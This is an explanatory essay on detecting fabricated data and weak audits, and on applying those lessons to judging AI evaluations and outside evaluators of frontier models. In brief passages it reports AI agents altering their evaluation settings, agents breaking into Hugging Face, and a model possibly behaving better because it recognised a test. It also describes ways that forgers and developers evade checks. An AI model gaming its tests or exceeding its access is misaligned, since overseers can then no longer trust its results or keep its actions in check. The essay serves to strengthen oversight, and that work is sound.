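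The figures for China suggest that, even if those seven countries produced more false data than others, this isn't the whole explanation either. Carlisle found no false data in the 39 Chinese trials he had without spreadsheets before the change of policy, but found it in 22 of the 48 he had with spreadsheets afterwards. Chinese research is unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so the earlier trials probably had similar problems that nobody could see.

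The exact rate is less certain, because Carlisle made every judgement himself and knew where each trial came from. He acknowledges that this may have biased him. He also missed some fakes at first and found them when he rechecked the same spreadsheets.

Spreadsheets reveal more than papers because they contain more numbers that have to be consistent with each other. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, while a paper typically reports averages and spreads for five measurements taken before treatment. Carlisle coloured repeated values, sorted the columns and looked for sequences that occurred twice. In one trial that the journal had already published, he found copied blocks of patient data only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet. In another trial, he noticed the repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and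 the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Checking summaries is much less reliable than checking raw records. One of Carlisle's methods tests whether the groups in a trial were more alike, or more different, at the start than random allocation would make them. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 had unremarkable results on this test. The test may also raise many false alarms. In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, Klang and Olsson (2026) applied it to 568 published trials from all areas of medicine, and it flagged 26.2% of them, although chance alone should have produced 10%. Allowing for authors who had mixed up two measures of spread reduced this to 20.6%. The test also assumes that measurements such as height and weight are unrelated. When Klang and Olsson assumed a strong correlation instead, the share fell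 to 9.2%. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for the spreadsheet, but it doesn't show that the data were invented.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several reviews concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths. Those reviews included trials that seem to have been partly or wholly fabricated, according to *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024). The spreadsheet from one trial contained repeating blocks of data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit. Reviewers' usual quality checks missed the problem because they assess the methods a paper describes, which can look excellent even if the trial was fabricated.

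### What happened when the journal asked everyone

Asking for raw records would be a poor test if honest authors often refused. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested patient-level data from every randomised trial it sent for peer review over nine months. The journal received data for 59 of 68 manuscripts (87%), although only 15 had mentioned data availability. Of the nine groups that sent nothing, one cited ethical concerns, another would send the data only if the journal accepted the paper, and one withdrew its manuscript.

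Most authors already had the file, so meeting the request honestly took them little work. Most were less ready with their statistical code, which only 24 groups clearly supplied in full. AI developers have less excuse for not supplying code, because they can't run an automated evaluation without it.

For six manuscripts (9%), the researchers reported errors in their own work after receiving the request, with no other prompting. Such requests can therefore help catch honest mistakes, which penalties for lying do little to prevent. A developer that expects someone to read its logs may read them first and discover, for example, that half the "failures" in a hacking test happened because the tools had crashed.

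Bramley did not check the values in the spreadsheets, so the study can't show how many contained false data. A refusal to share data also doesn't show that an author has something to hide. The judge then has only a summary and should give it about as much weight as a summary normally gets.

### Paying researchers to fabricate data

Carlisle could rarely be certain which trials were fake, so his study can't show how many fakes a check would miss. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes an experiment in which a team at Tilburg University solved this problem by paying for fakes.

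The team asked psychology researchers to invent results for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word. People respond more slowly when the word and the colour conflict, such as when "red" appears in green letters. Each forger invented an average response time and a standard deviation (how much a person's times varied) for each of 25 participants, both for matching words and for conflicting ones. Every forger received 100 euros, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win another 100. The team then compared 28 fakes with 21 genuine datasets from Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories had run the same task.

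Hartgerink measured each check by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of fakes that a check catches against the share of genuine datasets it wrongly flags, as the threshold for suspicion changes. The AUROC is the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine dataset. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. With 28 fakes and 21 genuine datasets, there are 588 possible pairs, so a check that scores 0.96 ranks about 564 of them correctly.

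| Check | What it examines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Whether the 25 standard deviations are too alike | 1.00 |
| Effect size | How much conflicting words slow people down | 0.98 |
| Combined test | Variance, correlations and last digits together | 0.96 |
| Correlation of average and spread | Whether slower people also vary more | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Last digits | Whether 0 to 9 are equally common | 0.38 to 0.51 |
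| First digits | Whether low digits are more common, as Benford's law predicts | 0.02 to 0.55 |

The variance check separated the fake datasets from the genuine ones perfectly. Real people vary in how consistently they respond, and the forgers had not put enough of this variation into their invented people. The forgers also tended to exaggerate the effect, and only three of the 28 fakes had an effect size within the range of the genuine datasets.

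The digit checks, among the best-known tests for fraud, were useless here. The forgers' last digits looked about as random as real ones. Benford's law holds for many natural quantities, such as town populations, but response times fall within too narrow a range to follow it. The forgers' averages fitted the law better than the genuine ones, so a judge who relied on it would mostly have accused the honest laboratories.

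Nineteen of the 28 forgers used random number generators, but this made little difference. The variance check still caught all 19, and the combined test scored 0.96 whether or not the forger had used a generator. This is probably because the forger still has to choose the pattern the generator follows, including how much people differ, how large the effect is and which measurements go together. The successful checks test those choices.

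The Tilburg team also ran an experiment in which 39 researchers fabricated only summary statistics. The best check caught nine of the fakes at a threshold that flagged none of the 36 genuine sets. Random number generators seemed to help the fabricators this time by making their exaggerated effects harder to spot. Both results fit Carlisle's finding that summaries give a checker much less information than raw records do.

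### Why the checks need genuine data for comparison

Statistical tests normally flag a result that would be very unlikely under an assumed model of genuine data. Used this way, the variance check and the combined test would each have flagged all 28 fakes and all 21 genuine datasets, because the models behind them did not match how real response times behave. The team could tell the two groups apart only by seeing how genuine data scored.

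The choice of genuine data matters too. Journals prefer to publish large effects, so published studies often exaggerate effects, as fakes do. Hartgerink recommends taking genuine data from large replication projects instead, because they report their results whatever they find.

Even with good comparison data, a judge should not treat a flag as proof. If 2% of datasets are fabricated, and a check catches all of them but also flags 5% of genuine datasets, only 29% of the flagged datasets will be fakes. The perfect score in the Stroop experiment comes from just 49 datasets on one task, and Hartgerink warns that it is probably specific to that sample. He recommends using these checks only for screening, and then investigating further with other evidence.

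### Datasets fabricated by language models

The Tilburg forgers invented their Stroop data by early 2017, before chatbots could do it for them. Early datasets faked with language models posed little threat. In 2023, Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician who screens medical trials for fraud, told Medical Device Network that every dataset he had seen from GPT models was "pretty poor".

Later fakes were better, particularly when the forger knew what the checkers would look for. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and seven colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye disease. About a third of their forensic tests (103 of 304) found signs of fabrication. Some patients had names that didn't match their sex, some first visits fell on weekends, and measurements that should have been related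 were not. The team then gave the model detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes and had it make 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on the new datasets found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Writing the instructions took some expertise, but a forger could reuse them with almost no effort.

Newer models can match an average almost exactly, but relationships between measurements remain harder to match. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026), Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues gave three models summary statistics for 1,000 real patients with hip fractures and asked each to generate 1,000 artificial ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages and standard deviations almost perfectly. But the summary statistics didn't include correlations, so the models had to guess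 them. Among the real patients, the correlation between the amount of rehabilitation and length of stay was 0.73. In the artificial data, it was 0.84 for Gemini, 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Momosaki and colleagues were studying whether artificial data could be useful for research, not trying to deceive a checker, and each model had only one attempt. A determined forger would try repeatedly or copy the correlations from a genuine dataset. Even so, without the real patients' data for comparison, a checker might have accepted any of the three correlations except perhaps the last.

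The study closest to AI evaluations, *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), looked at tables of results in papers on language processing, a branch of AI research. The researchers had language models write papers with invented results, then trained a detector to tell them from real ones. The detector relies partly on a mismatch between a table's labels and its numbers. Models imitate the labels well, but their numbers tend to be too tidy, with repeated values and smooth progressions. Three doctoral students trying to spot the fake tables by eye reached an AUROC of only 0.66.

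| Author of the fakes | Detector's AUROC | Fakes caught when it flags about 5% of genuine papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 22% |

Huang and colleagues had trained the detector on fakes by GPT-4o, and it lost most of its power on fakes by a newer model. The table also shows why a judge should not rely on the AUROC alone. Even with a score of 0.88, a judge who can tolerate few false accusations would miss almost four in five of the newer fakes.

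Other kinds of laboratory evidence have the same problem. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, a 2026 study of forged laboratory images, 24 experts were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI and genomics, argues that forensic checks increasingly fail to catch fakes with realistic noise, and that verification often requires the raw files, the instruments or the biological samples.

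Some of the Tilburg findings still seem to hold: raw data are harder to fake than summaries, relationships are harder to fake than averages, and a checker needs genuine data for comparison. The detection rates are much less likely to hold, because a forger can now ask a model to produce data that pass a published list of tests. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on scientific data generated by language models, argues that although genuine data should look statistically realistic, a realistic appearance doesn't show that anyone measured anything. A judge can therefore use these checks to catch careless forgers, but should not treat a clean result as proof of honesty.

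### Applying the checks to AI evaluations

A judge with access to the model and the test can often run an AI evaluation again and use the new runs as the genuine data for comparison. Medical editors lack this advantage because nobody can repeat a trial on the same patients.

The simplest check needs only the published score and the number of tasks. Suppose a developer reports that a model passed 37.3% of 40 tasks, each marked pass or fail. Fifteen passes would be 37.5% and 14 would be 35%, so 37.3% is impossible. Psychologists call this the GRIM test. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* explains that it checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible for the sample size.

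An impossible score may have an innocent explanation, such as partial credit or averaging over several runs. Over 11 runs of 40 tasks, for example, 164 passes in 440 attempts would round to 37.3%. The judge should therefore ask for the number of attempts before drawing any conclusion. With 40 tasks and one run, only 41 scores are possible, so a percentage carelessly made up to one decimal place will usually be impossible. With thousands of tasks, every such percentage is possible, so the test can't detect made-up scores. It also can't detect a forger who chooses a whole number of passes and divides by 40.

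Variation between runs is harder to get right. If a model had the same 37.5% chance of passing each of the 40 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of about 7.7 percentage points from one run to the next. But tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always passes 10 of them, always fails 20 and has an even chance on the other 10, the average is still 37.5%, but the standard deviation is only 4 points. A judge therefore can't work out the expected variation from the average alone. Five reported runs that all scored exactly 37.5% would look odd for this model, but would be normal for one set up to give the same answer every time. Running the test again a few times should show how much the scores vary. The judge can also check whether the model tends to fail the same tasks in the reported runs and the new ones, since a forger who gets the total right may still assign the failures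 to the wrong tasks.

Other parts of the record should agree with one another in ways that a forger may not think of.

| Record | What would look wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A run began before the model version existed, or every step took exactly 30 seconds | A clock was wrong, or the software pauses between steps |
| Token counts | Easy and hard tasks used almost the same number of tokens | A low limit cut off every run at the same point |
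| Speed | The model wrote ten times faster than it does for the judge | The developer used faster hardware |
| Compute bill | The logs show 2 billion tokens, but the bill covers 200 million | Another account paid for the rest |

Running 40 tasks five times each with 10 million tokens per attempt would use 2 billion tokens. A bill from an outside cloud company is harder to fake than the developer's own log, because the cloud company has a copy. But a developer that runs its own data centres may have only internal usage records. Even a genuine bill shows only how much computing the developer paid for, which it might have used for other work.

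The judge should also read some of the transcripts. The developer first hands over a list of all the runs, and the judge then picks some at random and asks for the full transcripts at short notice. A developer that kept its files can send them within the hour. The short deadline is a weaker test than it used to be, because a language model can write a plausible transcript in minutes.

A better test is to replay part of the transcript. When an AI agent tries to break into a computer, the transcript contains both the agent's commands and the computer's output. The judge can enter the same commands in a fresh copy of the test environment and see whether the output matches. Some details, such as the time, will differ even if the transcript is real. But someone who invented the output would have had to guess the file names, error messages and contents of a real system.

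Transcripts are also useful when nobody has cheated. A judge may find that a tool was broken or that the marking software recorded a correct answer as wrong. These mistakes make a model look less dangerous than it is, and they can't be seen in a table of scores.

### What raw records can't show

Checks on raw records are best at catching invented data, which a dishonest AI developer may not produce. Inventing patients saves a medical forger months of work, but an AI developer already has the model, so running it is probably easier than inventing transcripts that would match when the test is replayed. The easier way to mislead a judge is to run a weak test, or to run a good one repeatedly and leave out the bad results.

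A developer could run an evaluation ten times and hand over only the three most reassuring runs, with every timestamp, token count and transcript genuine. Gaps in the run numbers might reveal the omission, but renumbering files is easy. The compute bill is a more useful check. If the developer paid for 5 billion tokens during the test period and the logs account for only 2 billion, the judge should ask what the rest was for. There may be a good explanation, such as other research on the same account. Attested logs carry cryptographic or hardware-backed proof of what was run, but a developer who can choose which ones to hand over can still leave out unfavorable runs.

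Genuine records also can't show that the test was hard enough or that the developer tested the version of the model it plans to release. The judge can check the version by rerunning a few of the tasks on the released model and comparing the results, though this might miss a small difference.

In July 2026, AI agents under test altered evaluation settings, so false records could come from the system under test as well as from the developer. A judge should ask whether the system could have changed its own logs, scores or settings, and work from copies stored where the system could not reach them.

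## What audit frauds show about outside confirmation

A cloud company's bill is useful to a judge because the developer doesn't hold the only copy. Investors and regulators similarly rely on outsiders, such as a bank that confirms a company's balance or an accounting firm that signs its accounts. To deceive them, a company has to forge the outsider's answer or find an outsider who will sign without checking. In several audit frauds, doing so took very little money or effort. A field experiment in India tested a way to make such deception harder.

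### Confirmations that pass through the wrong hands

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth 24.6 billion euros when it joined Germany's main share index in September 2018. Its books later showed about 1.9 billion euros that did not exist, supposedly held in escrow accounts at two banks in the Philippines to cover the risks of handling merchants' payments.

The forgers faked bank documents confirming the balances, including the signatures of bank officers. Forging a letter and a signature costs almost nothing. One of the banks, BDO Unibank, dismissed an officer over the affair, so the forgers may have had inside help. But even a generous bribe would have been tiny compared with 1.9 billion euros.

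Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had approved the company's accounts in earlier years, and investors had relied on that approval. EY became stricter in 2020. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, its auditors spent months asking for confirmation directly from the banks but kept receiving copies and scans through intermediaries.

The forgery was exposed within days once EY contacted the banks itself. According to the Inquirer's *BPI, BDO*, a Philippine newspaper report, EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands about a document showing more than 800 million euros there. The bank replied that the document was "bogus" and that Wirecard had never been a client. BDO said it had no relationship with Wirecard either. Fortune (2020) reported that EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts on 18 June 2020 and that Wirecard's shares had lost 71% of their value by the next morning.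 In *Wirecard*, Wright interviewed the head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering agency, who said that none of the money had ever entered the country's financial system.

How hard a bank confirmation is to forge depends on who delivers it. A forger needs only a convincing letter if the confirmation comes through the company, but needs an accomplice to handle the auditor's enquiry if the bank's head office replies to it. The auditor should find the bank's contact details independently, since a forger can print a false phone number on the letterhead, and should not rely on the officer who supposedly signed the letter.

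A judge can do the same when a developer supplies a PDF from an outside laboratory that found no dangerous capability. The judge looks up the laboratory, sends it the PDF and asks whether it wrote the document and whether anything is missing. Answering takes the laboratory a few minutes. The second question matters because a developer could remove an unfavourable chapter from a genuine report.

### Auditors who don't do the work

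Asking the auditor directly doesn't help if the auditor forged the records. BF Borgers, an American accounting firm, had hundreds of clients that filed accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC (2024) found that the firm's staff, at the owner's direction, had copied workpapers (an auditor's records of what it examined and concluded) from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The copies described planning meetings that never took place and recorded approvals that the owner and a second reviewer had never given.

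Changing the dates in an old file takes minutes, while a real audit can take weeks. The BF Borgers fraud covered 369 clients and more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least three quarters of the filings relied on work that did not meet professional standards. Investors accepted the audits because they saw only the signed reports. If an investor had phoned the firm to ask whether a report was genuine, it could truthfully have said yes.

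SEC staff exposed the fraud by investigating the firm itself. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The combined $14 million is about $9,300 per filing, which may not be much more than the firm earned from some of them. The permanent ban on auditing companies that report to the SEC was probably a heavier punishment.

Many of the clients may have believed they were buying real audits. A developer that hired a careless evaluator could likewise believe it was getting a real evaluation, so penalties for lying would not deter it.

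An easy way to check for this kind of fraud is to compare two sets of workpapers. A judge could ask an AI evaluator for its notes on two different models. If the notes on the second model describe a software fault that only the first model had, that is evidence that the evaluator copied them. Similar wording alone is weaker evidence, because honest auditors also reuse forms.

### Counting how often an auditor finds a problem

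Someone judging an auditor without seeing its files may still be able to count the problems it reports. The allegations against Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies pass security audits, show what such a count can reveal.

Many businesses won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security measures. A Type II report covers how well those measures worked over a period, typically three months for clients of the company Delve. In the article *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who describes their employer as a Delve client, analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet. The same stock sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. Press accounts describe those 493 reports as nearly identical, but one shared sentence alone doesn't prove that.

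All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incident, and the same word was missing from that statement in every report. They also stated that no client had made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and used audit firms that signed whatever they received.

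If each company had an independent 5% chance of a security incident during the period, the chance of 259 clean reports would be

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about two in a million. The answer depends heavily on the 5%, as the table shows.

| Chance of an incident at each company | Chance that all 259 have none |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.0002% |

Many of the clients were small, and a company might count only serious breaches as incidents, so the true rate could be near the top of the table. The absence of customer losses is harder to explain. If each company had a 10% chance of losing at least one customer in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. Customer losses at different companies are not fully independent, so the real chance would be somewhat higher.

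Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told clients that the claims were false and that their reports were valid. The company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc., a business magazine. AllMind, a news summary service, reports that the chief executive later acknowledged gaps in the company's processes, attributed them to rapid growth, and offered clients free re-audits. He also blamed the leak on a cyberattack, having earlier blamed it on human error.

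Templates could explain the shared sentences and even the missing word, but they explain the identical test results less convincingly. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. Delve reportedly told one client that drafts were only a starting point, but in the examples DeepDelver compared, the final text differed from the draft only in the auditor's signature.

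The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had backed Delve but dropped it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed, though filing a lawsuit does not establish that the allegations are true.

If they are true, each extra report took little more than filling in a client's name and a few details. DeepDelver's employer negotiated a price of $6,000, down from $15,000, for SOC 2, a second certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. When DeepDelver approached one of the audit firms directly, a director offered both certificates for less than $2,000, which seems too little to pay for a careful audit.

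DeepDelver writes that many of the large businesses that received the employer's report accepted it without reading it. Others asked for one of the records behind it, the results of the penetration test. Nobody had carried out that test, and some of those sales fell through. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable, which gives buyers a reason to ask for such records.

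A judge can apply the same count to an AI evaluator by asking how many systems it has tested, how many had serious problems and what those problems were. An evaluator that has never found a serious problem may have tested only good systems, but the judge should ask for an example of a problem it would have reported.

### When the worst applicants want the certificate most

A certifier can also mislead without inventing anything, if its standards are low enough for untrustworthy applicants to pass. In the 2000s, websites could pay the company TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying that they met its privacy standards. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed,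 then installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio, the first figure divided by the second, is 0.45 here. Because this is below 1, the seal should have made a visitor less confident that a site was trustworthy.

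Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which here means that the sites most eager for a certificate are those with something to hide. A dubious site has the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It also had little incentive to refuse them, because it earned a fee from each site it certified. By Edelman's count, none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006 the share was 3.4% of 1,554. (He assumed that sites had not changed their behaviour in between.)

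The rival BBBOnLine seal required a more detailed evaluation, and its sites did better. But with only 287 sites, chance alone would produce three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time even if the seal made no difference. The stricter process was also slow, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. TRUSTe's rules also did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. That is a reasonable objection to calling such sites untrustworthy, although visitors probably thought the seal meant more than a proper privacy policy.

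TRUSTe's record of enforcing its own rules was weak. Edelman found that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per skipped review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the FTC's explanation that this was a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews. If a certifier has to repay at most what it earned from skipped reviews, it risks no financial loss by skipping them and keeps the fees if it isn't caught.

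### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

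The existing system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. This gap suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

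The readings supported that suspicion. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, and 73% of all their readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

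Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years. The research team chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

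| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The firms still weren't fully honest under the new system, since far more of their particulate readings than the engineers' fell just below the limit.

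The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants received all of it together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

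The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries and that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the system had continued longer.

### Conditions for relying on an outsider

Outside confirmation is worth most when the auditor controls the channel its information comes through, does not depend on the audited company for pay, and is itself checked. The table shows what a cheat would still have to do if a regulator met each condition.

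| Condition | How to meet it | Easiest remaining fake |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor controls the channel | It contacts the bank, laboratory or cloud company itself, using details it has looked up | Find an accomplice at the organization that answers |
| The auditor does not depend on the company for pay | Someone else chooses it and pays a fixed fee that covers the work | Bribe the auditor |
| Someone checks the auditor | A separate team repeats a random share of its work without warning | Bribe both teams, or invent only a few results |

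The repeat checks don't have to cover much of the work. If an auditor invents ten results and a second team has a 20% chance of repeating each result, the second team will repeat at least one invented result 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the auditor invents only three, the chance is 49%.

Doubt about an auditor quickly reduces the value of its approval. Suppose a careful auditor approves 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A judge who starts at even odds should be about 83% confident that an approved system is safe. Now suppose one auditor in three approves everything and the judge can't tell which. Auditors as a group then approve 97% of safe systems and 47% of unsafe ones, and the judge should be only 67% confident. If checks reduced the careless auditors to one in twenty, the judge's confidence would rise to 80%.

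The Gujarat system would be hard to copy where few organizations can do the work. Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated company operates, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in such cases. A regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on all AI developers and assign each evaluator to a developer for several years, while still having another team repeat part of the work.

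Until then, developers will often choose and pay their own evaluators. A judge can still ask for the contract and check whether the fee depended on the result and whether the developer could block publication. The judge should also compare the fee with what the work would have cost. If an evaluator charged $20,000 for tests that needed $50,000 of computing power and a month of expert time, either someone else paid the difference or the evaluator did not do all the work.

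## Judging an outside evaluator's report on a frontier model

An evaluator's contract and fee help show whether it was free to report bad news, but its ability to find any depended on what the developer let it see. By December 2026, outside evaluators had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI to assess frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time. The terms they published show how much their access varies.

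### Questions to ask of the report

| Question | Answer that weakens the report | Answer that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| What could the evaluator see? | Only the public product | Internal versions, test logs and staff |
| For how long? | A few days before release | Months, including part of the training |
| Which version of the model? | One the developer supplied, with no further check | One the evaluator matched to the version in use |
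| Who chose the scope? | The developer | The evaluator, which could follow up surprises |
| Who paid? | The developer, which may also offer more work | Someone else, as in the Gujarat trial |
| Who could edit or block the report? | The developer, without readers knowing | The developer could remove only secrets, and the evaluator could say so |
| What followed? | Nothing on record | A repair, which the evaluator then tested |

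METR puts some of these answers at the top of its reports. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR (2026) sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week of events. Six days may be enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but would be far too short to judge a company's safety practices as a whole.

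Readers can easily overlook which version the evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, the auditor may test the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter the week after the test. Or it may protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

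Timing can cause the same kind of error. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and wants this deeper access itself, but the argument holds whoever does the testing.

### Four levels of assurance

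Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The last column of the table is based on their lists of what an audit at each level would miss.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | Easiest remaining fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Give the auditor a false written statement |
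| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety cases, interviews across the company | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Hide the problem in a system the auditor doesn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; the models' inner workings, all relevant staff, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Compromise the monitoring system |
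| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Find a method of evasion that the system's designers never thought of |

By the paper's loose estimates, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-1 audit could therefore cost half a million dollars and still miss a developer's lies, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements as true. It is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as when a developer believes its safeguards work because it never tested them properly.

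AAL-2 makes lying much harder. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, ask staff in different departments how decisions are really made, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. A dishonest developer would have to prepare false logs that matched the results of the repeated tests and coach many people to give the same false account. It could still hide a project that appears in none of the sampled records.

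In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1. They recommended that level as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organizations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they openly acknowledge how little the lower-level audits can detect.

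METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest that practice has come to AAL-2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. But the assessment fell short of AAL-2 in some respects, because METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

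### What access allowed METR to contradict

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several. One report covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but disputed how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested there might be more, and the model might have behaved better because it recognized it was being tested.

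METR also considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record, so readers can't assume that METR would accept the same argument for the next model.

Anthropic revised the report between 11 February and 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the version it first received. Anyone judging an outside evaluator's report should ask for a review of the first version too, because readers can't tell from a review of only the final draft what the developer missed until someone pointed it out.

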